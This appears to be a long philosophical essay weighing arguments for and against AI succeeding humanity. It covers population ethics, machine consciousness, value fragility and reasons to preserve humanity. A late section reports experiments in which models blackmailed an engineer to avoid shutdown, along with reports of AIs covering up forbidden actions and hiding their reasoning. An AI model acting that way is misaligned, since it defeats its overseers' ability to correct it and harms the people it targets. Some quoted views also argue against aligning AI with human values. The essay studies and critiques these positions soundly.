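Many philosophers think the total view is wrong about cases like this one. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit showed that, on the total view, any population of very happy people is worse than some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. A successionist might accept it, as a few philosophers do, arguing that nobody can intuitively grasp what a trillion lives are worth.

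Shiller's reply is simpler, because his artificial beings would live better than humans. If there were 10 billion of them instead of a trillion, each with a welfare of 100, both the total and the average would be twice what they were with people. The average view would then also favour replacing humanity. On that view, even a single machine with a welfare of 51 would be better than 10 billion people at 50, which is a good reason to distrust it. The Repugnant Conclusion is therefore an objection to creating vast numbers of barely contented machines, but not to Shiller's utopia.

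### Doubts about consciousness

All of this assumes that the minds are conscious. Let p be the probability that they are, and suppose that they have no welfare otherwise. On the total view, replacement has an expected value of p × 1,000 billion, compared with 500 billion for keeping the people. The two are equal when p is one half. Even someone who cares only about total welfare should therefore keep the people if she thinks the minds are probably not conscious.

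There are serious grounds for assigning a low probability to AI consciousness. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation may not be enough. On that view, conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. Shiller replies that engineers are getting better at reproducing what neurons do, and that a machine with the right structure would behave as people do. He compares such machines to animals, which we believe have experiences because similar processes make them behave like us. But language models learn to talk about feelings from what people have written, so their conversation is weaker evidence of experience than the cry of an injured dog.

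The threshold also depends on numbers that nobody knows. With a hundred trillion minds instead of one trillion, replacement would break even at a probability of only half a per cent. An impartial observer would then have to risk all of humanity on a very unlikely outcome if the possible gain was large enough. Many people think this shows that something is wrong with maximising expected welfare when the numbers are so large.

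Conscious machines might also be miserable. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the trillion minds are conscious with a welfare of 1 each, a 20 per cent chance that they are conscious with a welfare of −1 each, and a 20 per cent chance that they are not conscious. Their expected total welfare is then 400 billion, less than the people's 500 billion. So even if the machines are probably conscious, the argument also depends on how likely their lives are to be good.

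Some people who welcome succession do so only if the AIs are conscious. The astronomer Martin Rees states this condition in the title of his interview with The Trajectory, *If they're conscious, we should step aside*. He regards humanity as a stepping stone to minds that design their own successors, and thinks wasting that opportunity would be worse than losing our species.

### Why wait

Extinction is permanent, whereas a decision to keep humanity can be reversed later, so even a successionist has a reason to delay. Suppose the trillion minds have a 60 per cent chance of being conscious. Replacing humanity at once would have an expected value of 600 billion, more than the 500 billion from keeping it for ever. But if people first find out whether the minds are conscious, they can choose replacement if they are and keep humanity if they are not. The expected value is then 0.6 × 1,000 billion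 plus 0.4 × 500 billion, or 800 billion.

Waiting would delay the start of good artificial lives, but if the new civilisation would last a million years, a delay of a thousand years would lose only about a thousandth of its value. The stronger objection to waiting is that it will not help people determine whether a machine is conscious if no experiment can settle the question. But people could still learn a lot about what makes lives go well, whether artificial minds are stable, and which parts of human life they had undervalued.

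Several people in Faggella's circle favour a slow approach. In Koetsier's interview, Faggella says that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio is open to eventual ascension but does not assume that the first AI from a race would create great value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith told Faggella in *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”* that AI could instead help people think more clearly and discover what is good. The successor would then be a wiser version of the present civilisation, which could decide later what else to create.

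The calculation changes if humanity is about to die out. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them, but they consider an artificial successor in case a threat such as an incurable virus brings humanity close to extinction. On the total view, a future without the successor would be worth nothing, so even a small probability of good artificial lives would be enough to justify creating it. This argument justifies having a successor in reserve but gives no reason to use it before humanity faces extinction.

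### Would the successors last?

Some critics of succession argued in 2026 that even an observer who cared only about the long-term flourishing of intelligence should prefer humanity. They appealed to the Lindy effect, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Billions of years of evolution gave humans traits for survival that nobody fully understands. AI has a very short record, and people have made most of the improvements to it so far. It might become able to destroy humanity long before it could flourish alone.

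An AI civilisation might be intelligent but not know what it needs to survive. Ants as clever as pigeons would have this problem if they lacked the instincts to dig nests, lay scent trails or look after their young. If they replaced ordinary ants, they would soon die out, because even a pigeon's intelligence would not be enough to work out what a colony needs. An AI civilisation would have to change from one generation to the next without being so cautious that it stagnated or so bold that it lost its good qualities.

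The ant example is persuasive partly because pigeons are not very clever. A superintelligence, by contrast, could study biology and history and might work out what it lacked. The Lindy effect is also a crude guide, because its prediction depends on what one counts. Life is nearly four billion years old, but *Homo sapiens* has existed for only about 300,000 years and industrial civilisation for less than 300. Most species that ever lived are extinct. An AI that people designed and trained also inherits some of the knowledge accumulated through evolution and human culture.

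A successionist could reply that AI might keep humans alive and learn from them if it got stuck. But if the AI's values were the problem, it might not want the remedy, and humans without power could not impose it. The argument raises the standard that a successor must meet, though it does not show that AI would fail. In the earlier example, the minds have twice the people's total welfare at any given time, so their advantage disappears if humanity would have lasted twice as long as they do.

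### Replacing people or adding minds

If artificial lives would be good, the total view implies that we should create them, but it implies that we should remove people only if people use something the artificial minds need. *Alignment and succession* describes an imaginary successionist who wants to replace forests with plastic plants that have all the useful properties of real ones and more. A commenter objects that a plastic forest would obviously be worse, and that the comparison should be with a forest that really is better. But even an excellent new forest would be a reason to cut down the old ones only if it needed their land.

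Shiller argues that it would, because artificial beings could make better use of the Earth. This conflict is real on a single planet but nearly disappears in the future Faggella hopes for. Suppose the resources of one Earth can support either 10 billion people at a welfare of 50 or a trillion artificial minds at a welfare of 1, and that AI eventually commands a thousand times those resources. If AI used everything to support such minds, total welfare would be 1,000 trillion. If it left the Earth to humans, the total would be 999.5 trillion, which is only 0.05% lower.

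A strict believer in total welfare would still take the last planet from humans. Anyone with the slightest doubt about machine consciousness or the total view should hesitate, because leaving humans one planet gives up very little and protects against being wrong. If the machines felt nothing, those humans might be the only people left for whom anything mattered. Torres's prediction that posthumans would not tolerate ordinary humans for long does not answer this point, because it concerns what the successors would do rather than what would be best.

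### Eigenism and the value of connection

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes to block replacement by changing what counts. He begins with the Repugnant Conclusion in modern form, a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living in place of a billion joyful humans. He also warns that people who accept such reasoning might release rogue AIs to take power from humanity. His alternative multiplies each being's well-being by its connectedness to whoever is judging, and adds up the results:

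S = c₁ × w₁ + c₂ × w₂ + c₃ × w₃ + … , with one term for every being that has well-being

Here w is a being's well-being and c is the share of the judge's identity that the being carries, through memories, relationships and projects. When the judge is a public official, the identity is the community's. Hendrycks thinks a mayor would betray Chicago by selling its parks to buy a supercomputer that feels intense bliss, because the supercomputer has no part in the city's life.

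Hendrycks bases his measure of c on the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's method for dividing credit for a joint result according to what each participant adds. In the simplest version, beings that carry the same piece of information split the credit equally. A friend who alone remembers a conversation gets full credit for that memory, while a million AIs with the same general knowledge each get a millionth of the credit for it.

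Suppose, in the running example, that 20 per cent of a community's identity is general knowledge that AIs share, and that only people carry the other 80 per cent. With people alone, S is 50. If a trillion generic minds at a welfare of 1 replace them, S falls to 0.2, because the minds carry only a fifth of the identity. If the minds live beside the people, S is about 40, because the minds account for nearly all of the shared fifth and their welfare is much lower. Hendrycks therefore wants new minds to join society slowly, through particular roles and lasting relationships, and would restrict their autonomy until they have.

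The formula rules out replacing people with barely happy strangers, but it does not rule out every kind of successor. As long as someone carries each piece of the identity, the shares add up to one, so S is a weighted average of well-being. In the example, generic minds that kept only a fifth of the community's identity would score 60 if their welfare were 300, which beats the people's 50. Shiller's argument concerns beings with much better lives than ours, so they might well score higher than we do.

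The answer is also not impartial, since Hendrycks rejects judging populations from no particular point of view. A community of AIs could apply the same formula, give most weight to its own history, and conclude that it should not make way for humans. Hendrycks hopes to avoid such conflicts by giving people and AIs so much shared history that each has a reason to protect the other. But closer ties also make it easier to justify replacing humans. If AIs came to carry 90 per cent of a community's identity and had a welfare of 60, they would score 54 (0.9 × 60) without any humans.

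## Whether AI would carry on human values

Hendrycks's formula gives AIs more weight the more of a community's identity they carry, but it cannot be used to predict how much they would carry. Many successionists say that AIs are humanity's children and will take after it. If so, succession is just the latest case of one generation making room for the next, and resisting it would be like a father refusing to let his children grow up.

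### Are AIs humanity's children?

Moravec developed this argument in *Mind Children*. For most of the history of life, parents passed on little except genes. Humans also pass on language, tools and knowledge, and now depend on this cultural inheritance almost as much as on the biological one. Moravec expected machines to carry culture without any help from genes, making DNA obsolete. They would work for people for a while and then become independent, as grown children do, while humanity faded away. He could accept this because he thought a person's identity lies in the pattern of activity in their head and body, whatever material the pattern runs on. On this view, a machine that carried on human thought could be part of the human family.

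Sutton made a more modest comparison in his interview with Patel, saying that people could choose whether to regard AIs as offspring and take pride in them, or as strangers and be horrified. The two men thought people might treat AI as parents treat their children, teaching them general principles without planning their whole lives. Sutton added that change should be voluntary. But whether pride would be justified depends on what the AIs are like, not on which attitude people choose.

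AIs come from people, but so do companies. The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested in 2018 that comparing AI to a company would be as accurate as comparing it to a child. He imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising profit in its own strange way. Humans would have founded it, but it might do nothing that any of them valued.

A child resembles her parents before they teach her anything, because her nervous system gives her hunger, pain, curiosity and a need for company. Even a badly neglected child has these. A language model starts with none of them and learns to write like people who have them. Comparing AI to a child works better for the posthumans that Torres describes, because a working copy of someone's brain would presumably keep that person's loves and fears, at least at first.

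In some ways, the makers of an AI have more influence over it than parents have over a child, because they choose what it reads and can retrain it if they dislike the result. Yet some successionists don't want them to use that influence. According to the Vox definition that Torres quotes, successionists think it is wrong even to align AIs with human values, because AIs could become morally better than us. The same principle would forbid parents from teaching their children not to hit each other.

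The comparison between AIs and children is weakest on consent. Most parents choose to have children, but a few companies are building AI and nobody has asked the rest of humanity whether it wants heirs. Parents also usually keep their house until they die, and in many countries they can leave it to someone else. So if AIs were humanity's children, they might deserve kindness and some help starting out, but they would have no right to everything humanity has while people were still using it.

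The economist Robin Hanson argues that human descendants would also come to hold values alien to ours, so much of the fear of AI is fear of the future. A devout medieval farmer would probably be appalled by modern Europe, even though its people descend from his neighbours. Hanson is right that the fair comparison is between AI and our distant descendants, because nobody can keep human values as they are. But the farmer would still meet people who love their children, get bored and cry at funerals, whereas AI might keep fewer of these human traits.

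### How much could be lost with one value?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the minds that shape it inherit human morals in reliable detail. But he thinks success would look like a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could never understand, and he would welcome it.

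Yudkowsky claims that a future could lose all its value because one part of human values was missing. A mind with every human value except boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. A mind that wanted pleasant feelings, but didn't care whether they were about anything real, would feel that it had helped a friend without helping anyone. If a mind made real discoveries but had no experiences, nobody would be there to enjoy them. His *In Praise of Boredom* picks sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and says that people might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved only these three.

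Whether losing one value would ruin the future depends on how values combine. Suppose a future is scored from 0 to 1 on each of ten values, and gets 1 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth. Its overall worth is 0.9 if the scores are averaged, but 0 if they are multiplied. Yudkowsky thinks the loss of certain human values would make the future worthless, as in the multiplied case, though he grants that this is not true of every value. It is plausible for consciousness, because novelty and friendship seem to matter little if nobody experiences them. It is less plausible for boredom. A future in which trillions of beings relived the happiest hour of their lives for ever would be a terrible waste, but many people would still prefer it to an empty universe.

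The argument also depends on a mind that pursues its goals to the limit. Some people hardly ever get bored, and they do no damage because they want many other things and share the world with people who want variety. But a powerful optimiser that gave variety no weight would sacrifice all of it for the smallest gain in something else.

In a 2024 series of essays on otherness and control, Joe Carlsmith argues that if small differences in values produce worthless futures once someone pursues them to the limit, as this reasoning assumes, then other people are dangerous too. Two friends who agree about nearly everything might want very different universes after a million years of reflection. Anyone who thinks values are that fragile should hesitate to give unlimited power to another person, as well as to AI.

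People usually manage such differences by sharing power, respecting boundaries and making compromises. Carlsmith would extend some of this decency to AIs, though he does not assume that they would return it. One of his examples is Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and spent thirteen summers among them in Alaska before one killed and ate him.

Yudkowsky argues that people who would welcome any successor are assuming human values without noticing it. They imagine an alien civilisation of conscious, curious beings who do many different things, not a machine that turns every planet into paperclips, his standard example of a powerful mind with a pointless goal. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* objects that pessimism often rests on this stereotype, and cites a Twitter poll as evidence. The poll can help explain why people are pessimistic, but it can't show whether they are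 right. But the paperclip machine is a poor picture of a language model, which doesn't get its aims at random because it learns from human writing.

Yudkowsky also says that the standard for judging whether any change is an improvement exists only in human brains. This is hard to reconcile with the friendly aliens he imagines, who evolved sympathy and boredom independently of humans. If evolution could produce these qualities twice, perhaps competition among AIs could produce them too.

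### Could competition produce values like ours?

Many people, Hendrycks among them, expect competition to favour selfish AIs instead. The AI researcher Beren Millidge disputed this in a December 2025 talk. Humans evolved under fierce competition and became capable of kindness anyway. Millidge argues that a group whose members cooperate can beat individuals who fight alone, so selection favours cooperation. Cooperators then need protection from cheats, so they evolve affection for reliable partners and anger at unreliable ones. Their cultures eventually turn these feelings into teachable ideas, such as justice, duty and charity. AIs that competed under similar conditions might develop something similar.

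Game theory shows why cooperation can pay even for the selfish. Suppose that two traders each decide whether to be honest or cheat. If both are honest, each gains 3, and if both cheat, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 5 and the victim nothing. A trader who will never meet the other again does better by cheating, whatever the other does. But suppose that after each meeting there is a probability d that they meet again, and that each trader stays honest until the other cheats, then cheats for ever. Their expected totals are:

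Staying honest: 3/(1 − d)

Cheating at the first meeting: 5 + d/(1 − d)

Honesty is worth at least as much as cheating when d is one half or more. If d is 0.9, honesty is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14.

Millidge says that cooperation depends on conditions such as repeated meetings, good memories and roughly equal power. An AI that could rob a trader and never need him again would have no selfish reason to be honest with him. Even AIs that did cooperate might not need anything like human morality. If they could read one another's minds, they wouldn't need anger to deter cheats. People follow the rule "do not steal" partly because they can't work out the consequences of every theft. An AI that could work them out might not need the rule.

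People who commented on the talk objected that human drives are partly arbitrary. They said evolution could have made social, tool-using animals with instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's, though both legs are good for walking. Another commenter distinguished friendship from cooperation for advantage, arguing that if all your allies would betray you as soon as they could gain from it, you would have no friends, even if the opportunity never came.

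AIs could also treat one another decently but not humans, just as people cooperate with one another to run slaughterhouses. Millidge's argument is a reason to doubt that one pointless goal will take over the universe, provided that many AIs share power. It is much less reassuring for humans, because competition that rewards AIs for cooperating with each other may also make people useless as partners.

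### Christiano's good successors

If some AIs might turn out well without sharing their makers' aims, it would be useful to know which. Christiano called an AI a good successor if handing it control of the world would be better than a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of building an aligned AI. If the future with an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so the future with a good successor must be worth more.

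He guessed that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about a quarter of the value that people lose by failing to align it, though he thought more study could change the figure to zero or to over 90 per cent. If that guess is right, the average unaligned AI falls far short of being a good successor, and people would have to identify the exceptions.

Christiano warned against using sympathy to judge whether an AI would be a good successor. An AI's welfare may matter, but people can't infer from that what it would do with the universe. Companies will also be able to train AIs to seem sympathetic. If an automated PepsiCo were better than humans at seeming human, anyone who opposed it would look monstrous.

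His case for trusting some unaligned AIs begins with the golden rule. Perhaps we should take a chance on a mind that is alien to us, as we would want aliens in our position to do for us. He then describes a scheme he calls insane, in which people would rerun evolution in a computer simulation until it produced a civilisation. They would test whether its members would hand over their world to a decent simulated civilisation rather than risk extinction. If so, people would hand this world over to them. If every civilisation did the same, the considerate ones would swap worlds and avoid the risk of extinction, while the selfish ones would get nothing.

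The scheme is completely impractical, and a simulated civilisation that guessed what was going on could pretend to be considerate. Christiano also relaxed the demand for inherited values only slightly. The simulated people would not be aligned, since they would follow their own aims, but they would have evolved as humans did and would pass the test only if they shared one of the best human qualities. He still preferred an aligned AI to any of them, because it would keep people's options open.

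### What would ants want?

An AI successor that sincerely wanted to carry on human values might not know how. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve their interests, and tells the story in seven short memoirs by the humans. At first the humans guard the colonies with spears and build bridges, but they never study disease, so an epidemic destroys colony after colony. In the next memoir, the humans have more freedom and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the nests.

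Stricter rules prevent the farms but make the humans less useful. If humans are only allowed to give information, they can tell the ants where food is but can't explain an infection. If they are only allowed to do things that ants would recognise, they can lead a sick ant away from the nest but can't develop a drug against the fungus. In a more ambitious version, the ant hill is sacred and nobody may change it, so humans colonise the galaxy to protect ants who stay on Earth and don't know what a planet is.

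In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans do. It decides that some would want to travel at nearly the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop faster. The Council's question may have no answer, because an ant that understood relativity would be so unlike other ants that its wishes would be weak evidence of theirs. If superintelligent AI were as far above people as people are above ants, it would have to apply human values to situations no human could understand, and people couldn't tell whether it had done so correctly.

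Conitzer thinks it might be safer to leave such decisions to AI if there are objective moral facts, since a superintelligence should be better than we are at finding them. But he asks whether we would accept the result if it turned out to be morally better to let humanity die out and fill the universe with a particular kind of lizard.

The gap may be smaller than this, since people can read, argue and learn, and a helpful AI could explain a great deal to them. Conitzer grants that people still have much to learn, but doubts that they can understand everything important. Physicists, for example, still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum mechanics after a century of work.

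### Small losses over many generations

Even if AIs understood human values and tried to pass them on, small mistakes could add up. If each generation kept 99 per cent of what it received, the share remaining after n generations would be 0.99ⁿ. A human generation lasts about 25 years, but a company might replace an AI model every six months.

| Generations | Share that remains | Time for humans | Time for AI |
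|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 250 years | 5 years |
| 100 | 37% | 2,500 years | 50 years |
| 300 | 5% | 7,500 years | 150 years |

If Yudkowsky is right about fragility, the losses could matter sooner than these shares suggest. If sympathy, boredom and consciousness each have an independent 1 per cent chance of disappearing for good in each generation, the probability that all three survive 100 generations is about 5 per cent.

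The illustration assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the rate of loss never changes and that every loss is equally important. AIs might get better at passing on their values. The illustration also ignores the possibility that some losses are improvements, such as the loss of enthusiasm for public executions, which few people regret.

The most important assumption is that nothing lost is ever recovered. If each generation also recovered 9 per cent of everything lost, the share would settle at 90 per cent, because each generation would then lose 0.9 percentage points (1 per cent of the remaining 90) and recover 0.9 (9 per cent of the missing 10).

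Babies are born with much the same drives however far the culture around them has drifted, which gives humans a built-in way to correct that drift. AIs have no such common starting point unless someone provides one. But they can keep exact copies of their ancestors and of the books they were trained on. A later AI could use these to check which human values it had lost, if it still cared enough to do so.

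### What today's models inherit

Recent experiments give some idea of how reliably current AI systems apply the values people train into them. In earlier tests, models in fictional workplaces sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to train this behaviour out of Anthropic's Claude models. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas, but its rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, the best version of the training reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

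A much smaller set of example conversations worked just as well, though they looked quite different from the test. In them, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. This training also improved Claude's behaviour on a broader set of tests. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have), the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent.

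The analogy with children fits better here than it did on consent, since Claude seems to learn more from reasons than from drill, as many parents say of their children. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical final training could still adopt different values if they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. Kutasov and colleagues reduced a model's rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent by training it on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. They suspect that Claude had learned to expect bad behaviour from AIs partly from science fiction, which would mean that AIs inherit people's fears about AI as well as their ethics.

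Some of what AI systems inherit seems to belong to a role, whereas a well-brought-up child usually keeps her manners whatever name she is called. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The later Claude Opus 4.5 still described its own beliefs differently from those it attributed to Claude.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, gave a less encouraging account in December. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AIs have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder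 to tell why they behave well when they do.

This is consistent with the results from May, in which Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score without reducing misconduct in separate audits. The effects of some kinds of training carry over to new situations and others don't, and the researchers admit that they don't fully understand why.

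Present models may compare well with people. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would each want if they knew more and could reflect for longer. He thought the choice between them would be close and that he would probably pick Claude. He was still very worried about the alignment of future models.

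Humans have supervised all these models. Anthropic's researchers noticed the blackmail, looked for its cause and changed the training. The 99 per cent example leaves out this kind of repair, which AIs would have to do for themselves after succession. Kutasov and colleagues showed that better values can survive the later training of a single model, but that is very different from a hundred generations of AIs training one another.

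## Reasons to keep humanity that do not rest on total value

Suppose AIs inherited human values, were conscious, and were far happier than people. On the total view, humans would then have little claim to resources that AIs could use better. Several philosophers have given reasons for human survival that would still apply, because they don't depend on whose lives would go best.

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) sorts opinion on such an extinction into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the process of dying out. On further-loss views, the world would lose something more. Pro-extinctionists think extinction would be an improvement.

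An equivalence view gives humanity the least protection. *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (Finneron-Burns, 2017) starts from contractualism, which roughly holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably object to it on their own behalf. Finneron-Burns considers four objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause people pain or death, and traumatise them. She accepts only the last two, because only they concern harm to people who exist. This rules out a massacre, but it might allow a slow succession if everyone lives a full life and nobody minds being among the last.

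### Life with nobody to follow

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks his audience to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects most people to be profoundly dismayed, even though they would never experience the collision. He also thinks few of them would weigh all the future joy against all the future torture to decide whether it was bad. People want the particular things they love to last, and don't just want the best outcome, whatever it is.

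The news would also change how they lived. A cancer researcher might give up, because a cure may be decades away and would now help people only briefly. Yet researchers already do this work knowing they may die before it succeeds. Scheffler concludes that in some respects the survival of other people matters more to us than our own. He thinks fewer people would want children, and he isn't sure that novelists and historians would carry on. The philosophers Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, were more optimistic that people would continue activities they value for their own sake.

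Scheffler also discusses a gentler case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody dies early but no more babies are born. James's characters lose interest even in food, sex and nature, according to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare. If real people reacted like that, Finneron-Burns's last objection would apply even to a peaceful extinction.

But neither case includes a successor. Suppose that an AI civilisation would take over when the last human died. Saving for one's grandchildren would still lose most of its point, and so would cancer research, since machines don't get cancer. A physicist, though, might happily carry on if she expected machines to build on her results.

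Scheffler's remarks about traditions give successionists some support. He says that people who belong to a tradition can think of themselves as looking after values that will one day belong to their successors, so the future seems more like a party they had to leave early than a gathering of strangers. AIs that kept up human traditions might provide the same comfort. But many traditions need human bodies. A machine could preserve every recipe, lullaby and wedding custom without ever being hungry, having a baby to send to sleep or falling in love. Those traditions would have stopped, even though the machine kept a record of them. Mathematics would survive much better than cookery because it depends less on having a body.

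Scheffler's argument therefore counts heavily against abrupt succession, and against gradual succession to AIs that care about nothing we do. It is weaker against succession to AIs that people welcome, because it depends on the attitudes of the living. But one generation can't decide the matter for the next, because the last humans will have projects of their own. Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of its final few generations. He expects impartial reasons to eventually favour extinction, so our descendants may face a tragic choice between those reasons and their own attachments and projects.

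### Keeping valuable things

*Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. A mother would not exchange her son for a cleverer and happier boy, partly because she values him as hers, which Cohen would call personal valuing. People can also value a thing as the particular thing it is, without any special connection to it. Someone who has never visited an old cathedral may still object to a plan to knock it down and build a slightly finer one. Cohen adds that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to improve everything.

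This bias has limits, as a review of Cohen's collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* makes clear. As a rough model, suppose that existing value counts k times as much as the value of a replacement. If artificial beings would have twice the total welfare of humans, any k above 2 favours keeping humanity. If they would have a thousand times as much, k must be above 1,000, and a bias that strong seems close to a veto. Cohen would probably dislike the model, because he argues that we value particular things themselves and not just the amount of value in them. But anyone who says the bias can be outweighed has to give some idea of when.

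Philosophers also disagree about why the bias would be justified, and the answer affects how much it protects humanity. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) bases it on the pain of severing people's attachments to things that are part of their lives. On that account, the bias protects humanity only as long as someone is attached to humanity, and people who grow up with AI companions may become attached to those too. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) explains many of Cohen's examples by historical significance, which a consequentialist can count as part of a thing's value. Humanity has a long history that no newly built civilisation could match, though AIs might claim that history as their own.

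Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, prefers what he calls object-affecting conservatism, which extends the person-affecting view from people to things, so that destroying a valuable thing is a loss for that thing. This view protects humanity more firmly, since it doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. But if the valuable things are individual people, a slow succession destroys none of them, because they would all have died anyway. Cohen's argument rules out slow succession only if humanity is itself a particular thing that can be lost, in addition to its members.

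Successionists also argue that humanity will change anyway, so there is nothing fixed to keep. Hanson's point about alien descendants is one version of this. But something can change a great deal and still survive. Chaucer couldn't have followed a modern English film, yet English has survived, which it would not have done if everyone had switched to Spanish. The successionists' argument therefore supports merging with AI better than it supports being replaced by it. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, try to turn Cohen's remarks into an argument against technologies that improve human beings. They find that the argument doesn't support a sweeping objection and may even favour enhancements that preserve what is valuable in people. Someone who follows Cohen could therefore accept a drug that prevents dementia and still refuse to be replaced by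 a machine with a perfect memory.

### Humanity as an end in itself

Johann Frick's *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) supplies the assumption Cohen's argument needs. Frick holds that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, as a wonder of nature or a great work of art might be. This gives people a reason to prevent extinction even if the happiness of possible people is no reason to create them.

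Frick's argument is the hardest of these to answer by making succession slow or voluntary. If everyone living near a unique forest agreed to let it die over two centuries, nobody would have wronged them, but the forest would still be gone. Similarly, a last generation of humans that died content would still have let something irreplaceable disappear.

However, preserving something doesn't require giving it power. A few thousand tigers, for example, are enough to keep the species going. If the same is true of humanity, AIs could take over the world and still preserve it by leaving a few million people on an island. Shiller already offers to keep some small human communities going, so he could accept Frick's argument and change very little. To show that humans should also keep their power, Frick would have to show that humanity loses what makes it valuable without it. That is plausible if the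 value lies in people shaping their own history, but less plausible if it lies in love, music and jokes.

Frick leaves open what counts as the survival of humanity. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns observes that few people, when pressed, think humanity is simply everyone now alive, and says it "almost seems like some corporate entity, independent of its constituent parts". That should worry defenders of humanity, because a company can survive the replacement of all its staff, and a successionist will ask why humanity couldn't survive the replacement of people by machines. If humanity is a biological species, machines can't join it, but then it is hard to see why its final value would depend on human DNA. Frick's argument is most convincing if humanity is a way of life that AI could carry on only in part, one that includes birth, childhood, ageing and death as well as culture.

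### Could AI finish humanity's business?

Knutzen's *Unfinished Business* (2023) begins with a different reaction to extinction: "Surely it isn't over yet!" Our ancestors took about a million years to move from one type of stone tool to the next, but modern people went from discovering cells to editing genes in a few centuries. Knutzen develops an idea from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who thought it would be a shame if humanity's exciting story ended with its long-term projects unfinished.

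Knutzen distinguishes perpetuation-value, the value of keeping something going, from progress-value, the value of completing a worthwhile project or getting closer to completing it. Art has no point of completion, so it can have only perpetuation-value. Science has a goal, which he describes as the systematic comprehension of nature. He compares it to a relay race lasting several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in the victory although they don't live to see it. A team can win without being a superhuman creature with interests of its own, and Knutzen thinks humanity can likewise have unfinished business. Whether humanity can have projects as a group is a separate dispute.

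He thinks progress has value beyond making people happier. Even if future people would be equally well off whether or not they discovered how common intelligent life is in the universe, he would find a future with the discovery more meaningful. He would also find it reasonable to choose a shorter future in which humanity fulfils its cultural potential over a longer one with more total welfare but little cultural development.

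AI is a hard case for Knutzen. If the aim is that somebody should understand nature, an AI civilisation could finish science for us, and probably faster. Succession would be no loss by that standard, and his argument might even recommend it. He writes that "some future human beings carry the baton forward", which suggests that whoever carries it must be human. But he also says that it doesn't matter which particular people carry it, and he doesn't explain why they have to be people at all. If a team builds a machine, teaches it everything the team knows and hands it the baton, it isn't obvious that the team has lost.

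One of the two better answers is that comprehension needs someone who comprehends. Knutzen imagines a chain of lights, spread from person to person, whose beautiful pattern nobody will ever see, and he agrees that making it would be pointless. A complete theory of physics stored in machines that experienced nothing might be just as pointless, but this answer fails if the AIs are conscious.

The other reason is that humanity may want to understand nature itself, rather than have something else do it. Someone who has spent years on a crossword might not want a stranger to fill in the last clues. But this makes the achievement matter partly because it is ours. Knutzen thinks it would be strangely narcissistic to care mainly about one's own contribution, and he could apply the same criticism to a whole species.

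AI could also weaken Knutzen's argument without replacing anyone. He accepts that once humanity had completed all its worthwhile projects, extinction would no longer be bad for leaving them unfinished. If AI finished science by the end of the century, science would no longer give humanity a reason to continue. He can accept this because he thinks unfinished projects are only one of several reasons extinction is bad.

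The *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* published a reply that avoids this result. Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, starts from Susan Wolf's account of a meaningful life, on which meaning comes from active engagement in worthwhile projects that one cares about. If the same is true of humanity, Knutzen is wrong on three points:

- Meaning doesn't run out when science is complete. Art has no end, and even keeping slavery illegal takes continuous effort.
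- Humanity doesn't need to have started a project already. A species that had drifted through history without science, art or moral reform would still have a reason to survive, because it could begin.
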